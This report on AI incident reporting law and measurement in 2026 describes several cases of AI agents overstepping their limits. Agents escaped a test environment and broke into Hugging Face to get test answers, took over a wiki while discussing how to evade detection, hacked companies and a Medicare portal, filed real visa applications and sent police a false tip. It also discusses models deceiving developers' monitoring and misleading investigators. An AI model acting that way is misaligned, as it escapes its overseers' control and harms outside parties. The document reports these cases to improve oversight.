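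Deliberative polling is a slow and expensive way to count cases, but it can help people decide what to count. PDIS asks whether a small group of people should set the standards for judging harm, and wants people who do not yet use AI to take part. They will not appear in any company's logs, but may still have views on, for example, whether a bank should use a chatbot to answer the phone. The organisers would still choose the briefing materials and the questions, which can influence the group's conclusions.

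### Who finds incidents first

Mumtaz and colleagues tried to measure how often the organisations behind AI systems discover harms before outsiders do. They started with the 1,123 records in the AI Incident Database that covered events from 2020 to 2026 and were relevant to governance after release. They then removed cases of deliberate misuse and misinformation, which left 568. After a further review, they also removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases, which left 480.

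Software then searched the reports for signs that someone had followed nine provisions: two from the EU's AI Act, five from NIST's voluntary risk framework, and two from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A word such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as a sign that someone had withdrawn the system. For each provision that applied, the software classed an incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

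Internal monitoring revealed only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest. For 370 incidents (77.1 percent), Mumtaz and colleagues found no public evidence of the post-market monitoring that the AI Act requires. Organisations recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5 percent of incidents, mostly after the harm had occurred and in response to outside pressure.

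The 77.1 percent figure, which Mumtaz and colleagues describe as a rate of non-compliance, is better read as a measure of how rarely public accounts of a failure mention monitoring. A news story about a faulty chatbot has little reason to describe the company's monitoring. The company may have monitored carefully and missed one failure, or may have seen the failure and kept quiet. Mumtaz and colleagues treated missing information more cautiously under the GDPR, where they classified 92.2 percent of the 219 relevant incidents as having insufficient evidence. The timing of the law is another reason to doubt that the figure measures non-compliance. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the Act's rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force, and that the July 2026 amendment postponed deployers' duties for one main group of these systems to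 December 2027. No developer could have broken the monitoring duty in 2021, three years before the Act existed.

Mumtaz and colleagues base their main policy conclusion on a comparison between incidents that organisations found internally and those that outsiders found. Of the internally found incidents, 87.5 percent (21 of 24) counted as at least partially compliant with the monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3 percent (24 of 456) of the others. A statistical test shows that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the coding rule for this requirement combined monitoring-related words with the method of detection, so internal discovery itself helped an incident count as compliant. The pharmacy chain's units error would have scored well if the chain had found it in its own logs, but probably badly if a journalist had found it a day earlier, even though the chain's monitoring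 was identical.

The comparison under the NIST framework is less circular, because its listed coding rules rely on what the reports describe and do not include the method of detection. The gap is smaller there, at 95.8 percent against 58.1 percent, but may still be overstated, since reports on internally detected failures will tend to mention monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that 24 cases is a small sample and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. But they suggest that internal monitoring could raise compliance with the AI Act from below 10 percent to above 85 percent, though some of that rise would follow from the scoring rule alone.

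Even the 24 probably understates how much companies find for themselves. Faults that a company detects and quietly repairs never enter the database, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. They also excluded deliberate misuse, the kind of case that companies most like to publicise, such as the scam networks in OpenAI's reports. Their data still support a narrower but useful finding that when an accidental or careless harm became public, someone outside the organisation had nearly always brought it to light.

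### Helping people report

If outsiders reveal most public incidents, it matters how easily they can report one. The simplest way is to complain to the company, which can check its logs but can also ignore the complaint or keep it private. Complaining to a public body avoids that problem. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A parent whose child took the wrong dose could do this, but only with grounds to suspect that a rule had been broken. Most people know only what the chatbot told them and what happened next, so a useful complaint form would ask for little more than that and let the authority's staff identify the model.

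Researchers can find flaws before anyone is hurt. In computer security, a researcher who discovers a weakness usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. This is harder with AI. The same attack may work on several companies' models, so the researcher has to contact all of them, and retraining may reduce a fault without removing it. Companies' terms of use also commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which this testing requires, so a researcher may lose an account or receive a legal threat for doing useful work. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise by the company not to punish people who test in good faith and report what they find.

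Relying on a company for access can also restrain researchers. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine it, but OpenAI set the terms of the review. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have to weigh how hard to press a company that can end their access. The Nightingale researchers did not have this worry, but they had far less evidence.

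Employees can see what neither group can, as OpenAI's staff did while the wiki was still secret. They told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. California's frontier AI law forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report violations of that law or a serious danger to the public. Because both laws protect only certain kinds of reports, someone who reveals conduct that is embarrassing but lawful and not catastrophic may have no protection. The wiki takeover could well be such a case.

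None of this would have done much to help the wiki's moderator, who needed to know whom to contact. Wikimedia asks AI companies to run their agents so that non-profit website owners can easily identify them and choose how to deal with them. If each agent had carried a verifiable label with an address for complaints, the moderator could have written to OpenAI in June. A label would make honest mistakes much easier to report, but it would not stop an agent that hides its identity, and some of the agents on DseWiki did discuss how to avoid detection.

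### Reporting beyond the largest models

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, covers the developers of models that take a great deal of money and computation to train. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), two researchers at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab argue that this leaves out much of what could go wrong. They cite a University of Toronto experiment, which showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download and run could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A threshold based on the resources used in training would not cover such a model. Matias and Zhang would look instead at how independently a system acts, which tools it can use and where people deploy it.

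They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. When an agent is built on an open-weight model, the company that built the agent or the hospital that uses it may be the only one able to notice a failure.

Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, together with strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also call for common standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows, because without them the information companies disclose will be unreliable. They argue that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for its results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. If so, an investigator who asks an agent what it did would need another way to check the answer.

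The case for wider reporting is strong where harm depends more on the setting than on the model, as it did with the sick children. But a duty that covered every business with an AI agent would produce far more reports than one limited to a handful of developers, and many would come from small firms with nobody trained to write them. Serious reports could go unread unless the agency that receives them has enough staff to sort them.

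## Who must report what, to whom and how fast

The AI reporting laws in force in December 2026 cover much less than Matias and Zhang want. In the EU and the United States, they apply mainly to developers of the most powerful models and require reports of only a short list of events. China's rules cover more companies but deal with illegal content. Older laws on particular products, such as cars and medical devices, also require reporting.

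### The duties

| Law, and its status in December 2026 | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Publicity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55: in force | Serious incident | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No duty to publish | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover |
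| EU AI Act, Article 73: little practical effect before December 2027 | Serious incident | Developers of high-risk systems | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened; AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | No duty to publish | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53: in force | Critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation |
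| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315: from the start of 2027 | Critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models | State authorities | 72 hours | In New York, a yearly report by the state | In New York, up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's generative AI measures of 2023: in force | Illegal content | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | The competent authorities | None fixed | No duty to publish | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

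Article 55 is the EU duty that matters now. It requires developers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how to comply. Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code sets fixed periods for the first one: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

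Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, as did Article 72, which requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after release. But they apply to almost nobody yet, because the July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

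Some systems may never come under Article 73. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their developers significantly change the design after it. A company that sells a hiring tool today and doesn't change its design would be exempt, unless the tool is meant for public authorities, in which case the deadline to comply is August 2030. Another change sends some reports on high-risk systems directly to the AI Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Developers who miss an Article 73 deadline risk the fines in the table. Authorities can also restrict or withdraw a product, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

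Fischer and Presta expect the New York and Illinois laws to set a shorter reporting window than California's but keep essentially the same definition of what to report (*AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). China's measures also require companies to give users a channel for reporting problems (Wei and Heim, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2025).

### What counts as a critical safety incident

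The three state laws list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model against its own developer, under certain conditions

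In California, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers may have to report before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell the state unless someone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this defeats the purpose of reporting, because if only mass injury or enormous damage triggers a report, the government will learn little that it could not read in the news.

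The deception category applies only when three conditions hold. The model must use deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, it must do so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and the way it does so must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer who catches a model lying about a finished task would still have to decide whether the lie undermined a control and whether it demonstrated that higher risk.

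None of the three states would require a report about the 48 children who fell ill after the pharmacy chatbot's advice. They suffered bodily injury, but nobody had stolen the model's weights or lost control of it, and the harm was far below the catastrophic threshold. In the EU, Article 55 might require a report if the chatbot ran on a model with systemic risk and a child became seriously ill. But the model's developer would have to make that report, and it is the pharmacists who know about the children.

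### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena check the incident against the three conditions of the deception category. The agents got round their restrictions and used stolen information, which may count as deception, but the public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide what they did. A second condition is that the test was not designed to elicit the behavior. This is probably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, not to prompt an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

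Almost any gain in ability raises the possible damage, so the condition would mean little if agents demonstrated a higher risk just by being able to find an unknown software flaw and escape through it. California officials decided that the incident fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Arnold and Llerena see a flaw in the definition itself, because a developer needs to know whether a model deceived it before it has to report, although reports are meant to help people find that out.

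OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt that the break-in fits any of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. They note that the Commission's guidance, which includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that similar ones in future may escape the duty. The duty is clearer under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed and which sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer that had not signed the Code could dispute the duty for much longer.

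The Act also exempts research, and lawyers argue that this puts tests before release beyond its reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat the escape as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This matters because models under test can be more dangerous than those on sale. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking, and one of the two models was more capable than anything it had released.

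The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In October, after judging the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, it sent requests to both companies. Anthropic's Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. The Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January.

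### The wiki and the software registry

The takeover of DseWiki is a weaker candidate for a serious incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, checks it against the Act's definition and finds no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure and no known breach of fundamental rights. The moderator spent many evenings deleting pages, but that falls well short of serious harm to property.

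Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki takeover. A Commission spokesman said on 7 September that an incident report had arrived, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), and that it came from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported it. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI sent an informal report. Hennis points out that the Commission did not say which article the report came under or when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI acted "without undue delay".

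Euractiv mainly covers a different case, in which OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May 2026. Independent researchers revealed it in September, and the Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv suspects that the company interprets the word "serious" narrowly. If so, the law is vague enough to allow this, and the AI Office will learn about such cases from the press.

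### Harm from several systems at once

A developer can investigate its own agents, but responsibility is less clear when a harm arises between systems that belong to different companies. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident comes from one system and one event. It cites pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which reacted to one another until prices rose, although nobody had agreed to raise them. It also cites a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attacker split the work into tasks that each looked innocent.

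The Act's own definition is broader than this reading of the guidance suggests, because it covers a malfunction that leads to harm "directly or indirectly". A bigger obstacle is that each petrol company sees only its own software setting sensible prices, so none has a failure to report. Higher prices would also be hard to fit into the Act's list of serious harms. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the Commission to let outsiders report in confidence. That would help here, because a motoring club that compares prices across the country could see a pattern that no single company can.

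### Visa forms and the federal response

Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test. The federal government has instead issued a mix of demands and voluntary guidance, much of it in October 2026.

That month, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed visa applications with the US government. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy did not load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

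The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report these incidents to federal officials. Fischer and Presta still found a gap when they reviewed the rules at the end of November, although the task force's demand sounds like a legal duty.

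The day after that meeting, NIST and two federal security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if this affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications seem to fit this definition, though they would almost certainly not be a critical safety incident in California. The definition leaves out cases where an attacker is the primary cause, so it would not cover the applications if someone had hidden an instruction on a web page telling the model to file the forms.

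### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams and pesticides, and identified seven choices that the designer of any reporting system has to make. We can compare such schemes by these choices. The table shows them for an invented case in which a health ministry wants reports of chatbots that recommend wrong doses.

| Choice | If the ministry wants to learn | If it wants to hold companies to account |
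|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Prevent the next wrong dose | Penalise or correct those responsible |
| Who reports, and to whom | Pharmacists and engineers, to a research body | Developers, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety, and rights such as medical privacy |
| How far the risk has gone | Near misses as well as harm | Harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Open |
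| What happens afterwards | The body shares the lessons | The regulator audits and fines |

Wei and Heim distinguish four stages in how far a risk has gone. The pharmacy chatbot's confusion of pounds and kilograms was a hazard while it existed only in the software. It became a situation once the chain put the chatbot in front of parents. If a pharmacist had caught a wrong dose, that would have been a near miss. When a child took one, that was a harm event.

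The goals in the two columns conflict, because an engineer who expects a fine will not volunteer a mistake. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage to pursue both goals, and they suggest building separate systems where a government wants both. Article 73 combines the two goals. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the duty to report is meant to provide an early warning system and establish clear accountability.

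Separate reporting systems can also reach people who know different things. In the US, reports of pesticide poisoning come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, among others. Knowledge of AI incidents may be just as scattered. But overlapping systems need a way to identify reports of the same event.

### Mandatory or voluntary

The way two companies handled incidents in 2026 is a good reason to make reporting a legal duty. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month to tell the government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta recount both cases,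 and add that OpenAI apologised for its handling of the Australian one.

Arnold and Llerena argue that companies that voluntarily publish an account of a failure attract more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet. Requiring every frontier developer to report failures would remove that disadvantage.

But voluntary disclosure has also produced some of the most detailed accounts so far, including OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's account of its visa applications. The state laws would have produced much less detail, because they require little more than the date and a brief summary. Governments also cannot easily compel engineers to be frank about what they got wrong.

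A developer that spends billions of dollars on its models can afford to fill in a short form, but a detailed report is a greater burden if it falls due while engineers are still trying to stop the damage. At that stage, Arnold and Llerena would ask only for a simple notice, with a full report once the company has dealt with the incident. The guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* explains that Article 73 similarly lets a developer send an incomplete report first and complete it later. For less urgent events, Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports, which METR has argued would also stop companies from rushing their assessments just before a release.

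It makes sense to require reports from the handful of frontier developers, because they have most of the evidence about their own models and good reasons to keep it private. Pharmacists, website owners and small firms have less reason to hide what they know but not much time to report it, so a simple voluntary channel would probably get more information from them than the threat of a fine.

### Harm only, or near misses too

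Near misses can show what is likely to go wrong while there is still time to fix it. Hoefer writes that close calls can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. If pharmacists had caught and reported 30 wrong doses before the first child fell ill, the chain's engineers could have found the confusion over units in February instead of March.

The argument is stronger for frontier models, where the harm that triggers a legal duty to report may be very large. The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage, but it showed that agents could escape from a test environment, and a more destructive escape could begin the same way. GovAI therefore recommends that mandatory reporting regimes include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

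Hennis points out that the EU's AI Act does not mention near misses, but the Code of Practice mentions them three times. Signatories have to reassess their safety framework when serious incidents or near misses suggest that risks are no longer acceptable, and have to consider such events when they identify risks or update their reports on a model. They therefore have to learn from near misses, but they don't have to report each one to the AI Office, so a competitor with the same weakness may never hear of it.

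The usual objection is that regulators would receive too many trivial reports. If a developer runs 2 million agent tasks a week and one in 10,000 includes an attempt to do something forbidden, that single company would have 200 attempts a week, or more than 10,000 a year. Most would be of no interest, such as an agent trying to open a locked folder and giving up. The federal agencies define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. That definition would exclude many of these attempts, but engineers could argue at length about the rest.

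The volume of reports is manageable if the law does not treat every event alike. If 1 percent of those attempts got past a safeguard, the developer would have to describe only two a week individually and could report the rest as totals by type. Arnold and Llerena would select events by how much they are likely to change people's understanding of the risk. An unexpected event would qualify, as would one that reveals advanced ability in a dangerous field or a failure of safety measures. They also want regulators to be able to revise the list, because a type of event that was alarming in 2026 may be routine and well understood a year later.

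### Protection for early reporters

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that the same report would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew and when. Lawyers who anticipate this will advise the company to write as little as possible.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbour arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. The Code of Practice already contains a milder version, which states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to Hennis, this helps a developer with a doubtful case, because filing a report no longer looks like admitting fault. But the statement does not prevent anyone from using the facts in the report against the developer.

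The case for full liability is that companies should compensate the people they harm, even if they report the harm quickly. Otherwise, the regulator would learn from a child's poisoning while the parent went uncompensated, and companies would have less reason to be careful in the first place. Liability may already be weak. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack, because the main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation. If so, a broad safe harbour would further reduce an already small incentive to be careful.

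A narrower protection avoids most of this. The law could bar using the report itself as evidence and spare a company fines for minor failures it disclosed early. The parent could still sue and prove the case from medical records and the chatbot's logs. The protection should lapse if the company hid something or did not fix the fault. Even this protection could make it harder for victims to win, because they often struggle to prove what happened inside a company and the report may be the clearest account that exists. Nobody can yet show that AI companies would disclose more in exchange, but a pilot would test this.

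### The incentive not to look

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its systems badly can report later. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October, Hoefer reports, and the police criticised the delay of about two months. Yet Anthropic would probably have met a 15-day deadline that started on the day of discovery. With a 72-hour deadline, the police would have been told a few days sooner at most.

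A duty to report may even discourage companies from looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies must report only what their risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, they gain by doing fewer of them or doing them badly. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements and let companies submit some findings in anonymous or aggregated form, so that a diligent developer does not look worse than a careless one. GovAI would also specify which data developers must preserve, so that a company could not delete its logs and then claim it had nothing to report.

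The Code of Practice lists public forums among the places developers may monitor to learn how people use their models. A developer that monitored them could have found thousands of its agents' messages on DseWiki without waiting for the moderator or Reuters. But the Code offers forum monitoring as one method among several, and the monitoring duty in Article 72 covers only high-risk systems.

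## Measuring harm when both the systems and their use change

Laws that require monitoring leave open how to measure what the monitors find. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that neither Article 72 nor the Code of Practice prescribes a method for analysing the data that developers collect. Without one, it is easy to mistake a popular system for a dangerous one. The number of reports depends on use as well as danger:

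reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

For the pharmacy chatbot in March, that is 200,000 × 24/100,000 × 25% = 12.

### How a count can rise while a system becomes safer

Suppose the form that asks parents to pick a unit cuts the harm rate to 4 per 100,000 conversations, and use of the chatbot then grows to 3 million conversations a month. If parents report the same share of cases as before, the pharmacists will hear of 30 sick children. Reports have risen from 12 to 30, and the true number of sick children from 48 to 120, although each conversation is only a sixth as dangerous. A hospital needs the total to plan its staffing, while an engineer needs the rate to judge whether the form works.

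The number of reports can also change because parents become more or less likely to report. If a newspaper covers the story and half the parents now report instead of a quarter, the pharmacists will hear of 60 children even though no more have fallen ill. The drop from 12 reports in March to 3 in May could, in principle, have happened because a smaller share of parents reported. At the March harm rate, May's 300,000 conversations would have made 72 children ill, so 3 reports would mean that only about 4 percent of parents had reported. Such a large fall in two months is unlikely, which is a good reason to believe that the form worked. The chain could check this by phoning a sample of parents.

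Comparing harm across two periods is often easier than measuring it in either one, because a constant reporting rate cancels out. If reports double while exposure quadruples, the harm rate has halved, whether people report 5 percent of cases or 50 percent. The calculation fails if the reporting rate changes between the two periods, as it might after a lawsuit, a news story or a new reporting law.

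### A method for imperfect data

Mengesha and colleagues turn this comparison into a procedure, borrowing from epidemiologists, who also work with incomplete reports and populations of unknown size. An analyst starts by writing a question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For the pharmacy, the question could be "Among parents' conversations with the chatbot (subject) that ask about a child's dose (opportunity), in how many does it recommend too much (risk event) per month (timeframe)?" A different analyst might count sick children instead of wrong answers and get a much smaller number. Both questions are legitimate, but writing out the four parts makes it obvious that their answers are not comparable.

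The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues sort evidence into four tiers:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash reports filed with a regulator.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources, such as a survey and a company's user numbers.
3. A plausible range from experts, when no public figures support even a rough estimate.
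4. Abstention, when the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The true number of harms is at least the number of genuine cases in public incident databases. An estimate that combines harm and exposure is only as reliable as the weaker of the two, so excellent data on harm cannot make up for a guess about exposure.

The last step combines the trend in exposure with the trend in the harm rate. The table shows the four possible trajectories for the pharmacy chatbot, starting from March's 200,000 conversations and 48 sick children.

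| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested response | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention, including a search for causes | 400,000 conversations, 30 per 100,000: 120 sick children |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring in case safeguards fail | 1 million conversations, 12 per 100,000: 120 sick children |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for the people still exposed | 100,000 conversations, 60 per 100,000: 60 sick children |
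| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current approach | 100,000 conversations, 12 per 100,000: 12 sick children |

The escalating and mitigating examples can both end with 120 sick children because a trajectory shows direction, not scale. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a mitigating harm can be large and still growing. They also want a full analysis to subtract any harm the system prevents, such as wrong doses that parents would have given without the chatbot.

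If the analyst cannot establish either trend, the question is unclassifiable. This result is useful when it shows a regulator which figure is missing. It also stops people from assuming there is no harm because there is no data. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that one question takes an hour or two to evaluate, so a small organisation could try the method on the harms it cares about.

### Chatbots and conversations about suicide

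In their main demonstration, Mengesha and colleagues study a harm that seldom reaches the news. They look at conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count those in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and compare 2024 with 2025. Because they count bad responses, they do not have to settle whether chatbots cause self-harm.

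They found no public source with this number, so they had to build it from parts. The most important part is the estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, so this would be nearly 1.3 million people a week worldwide.

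To estimate exposure, Mengesha and colleagues took ChatGPT's weekly users, kept the roughly 18 percent who live in the US, and scaled the result up to include other chatbots, using each one's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent to these user counts. For 2024, an average of roughly 50 million weekly users gives 75,000 relevant conversations a week, or about 4 million in the year.

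To estimate harm, they needed the share of these conversations that went badly, which they took from OpenAI's tests of successive models. They assumed 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8 percent from October, after it updated that model. Multiplying month by month gives these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
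| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer (0.55) is correct apart from rounding. The trajectory is mitigating. A conversation about suicide was a little over half as likely to produce a harmful response in 2025 as in 2024, but the number of these conversations grew so much that harmful responses rose by 1.6 million.

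To express their uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues let each harm estimate be too high or too low by a factor of up to 2, and each exposure estimate by a factor of up to 1.5. They then draw many random combinations within roughly these limits and classify each one. In the published result, 58.6 percent of the combinations are mitigating, 31.6 percent are unclassifiable and 9.8 percent are escalating.

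These percentages are more cautious than ordinary probabilities because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about the direction of a trend. Before this adjustment, the rounded estimates in the table give about 82 percent mitigating, 14 percent escalating and 4 percent unclassifiable. The decimal places mean little, since the factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough judgements.

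### How much depends on OpenAI's figures

The 0.15 percent figure has almost no effect on the change in the harm rate, although it looks like the weakest part of the estimate because it comes from one company's first analysis and Mengesha and colleagues apply it to two years and every chatbot. If the true share were 0.30 percent, relevant conversations and harmful responses would both double, and the ratio would still be 0.56.

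The totals depend on the share of users who had conversations showing signs of suicidal intent in 2024. If that share was only 0.05 percent, exposure that year would have been about 1.3 million, and it would have grown ninefold by 2025 instead of threefold. OpenAI warns that its estimate may change materially, since small differences in measurement matter a great deal for something so rare. For example, a classifier that finds every user who shows signs of suicidal intent but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others would turn a true share of 0.15 percent into a measured 0.25 percent.

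The ratio of 0.56 depends mainly on the failure shares of 60, 20 and 8 percent, which come from tests on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A response could also fail by not fully meeting OpenAI's standard, which is less serious than encouraging suicide. The number of harmful conversations was therefore probably much lower than 4 million. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in real use as in the tests, the total for 2025 would be 400,000, but the ratio would still be 0.56.

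The ratio would be wrong if the tests exaggerated how much the models improved. For the October update, two measurements agree fairly well. Failures in the automated test fell from 23 to 9 percent, a drop of about 60 percent, and OpenAI estimated a 65 percent drop in real conversations. The measurements agree less well for the comparison with GPT-4o, the model that GPT-5 replaced. The fall from 60 to 8 percent is a drop of 87 percent, but clinicians who judged answers from both GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5 found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from GPT-5. With the clinicians' figure, the ratio would be roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so the harm rate would still have fallen, but by much less.

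Treating all chatbots alike is a larger assumption. By the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the web traffic went to ChatGPT's competitors, and Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the largest competitor. If the other chatbots had continued to fail 60 percent of the time throughout 2025 and accounted for 35 percent of relevant conversations, the overall harm rate would have been about 0.43 and the ratio about 0.71.

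The average risk can also fall while the risk to one group of users grows. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, many of whom use character platforms, where a chatbot plays a persona and tends to agree with the user. Character.AI, the largest of these platforms, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analyzing teenagers and character platforms separately, which would be more useful to a parent or regulator than a figure for all users.

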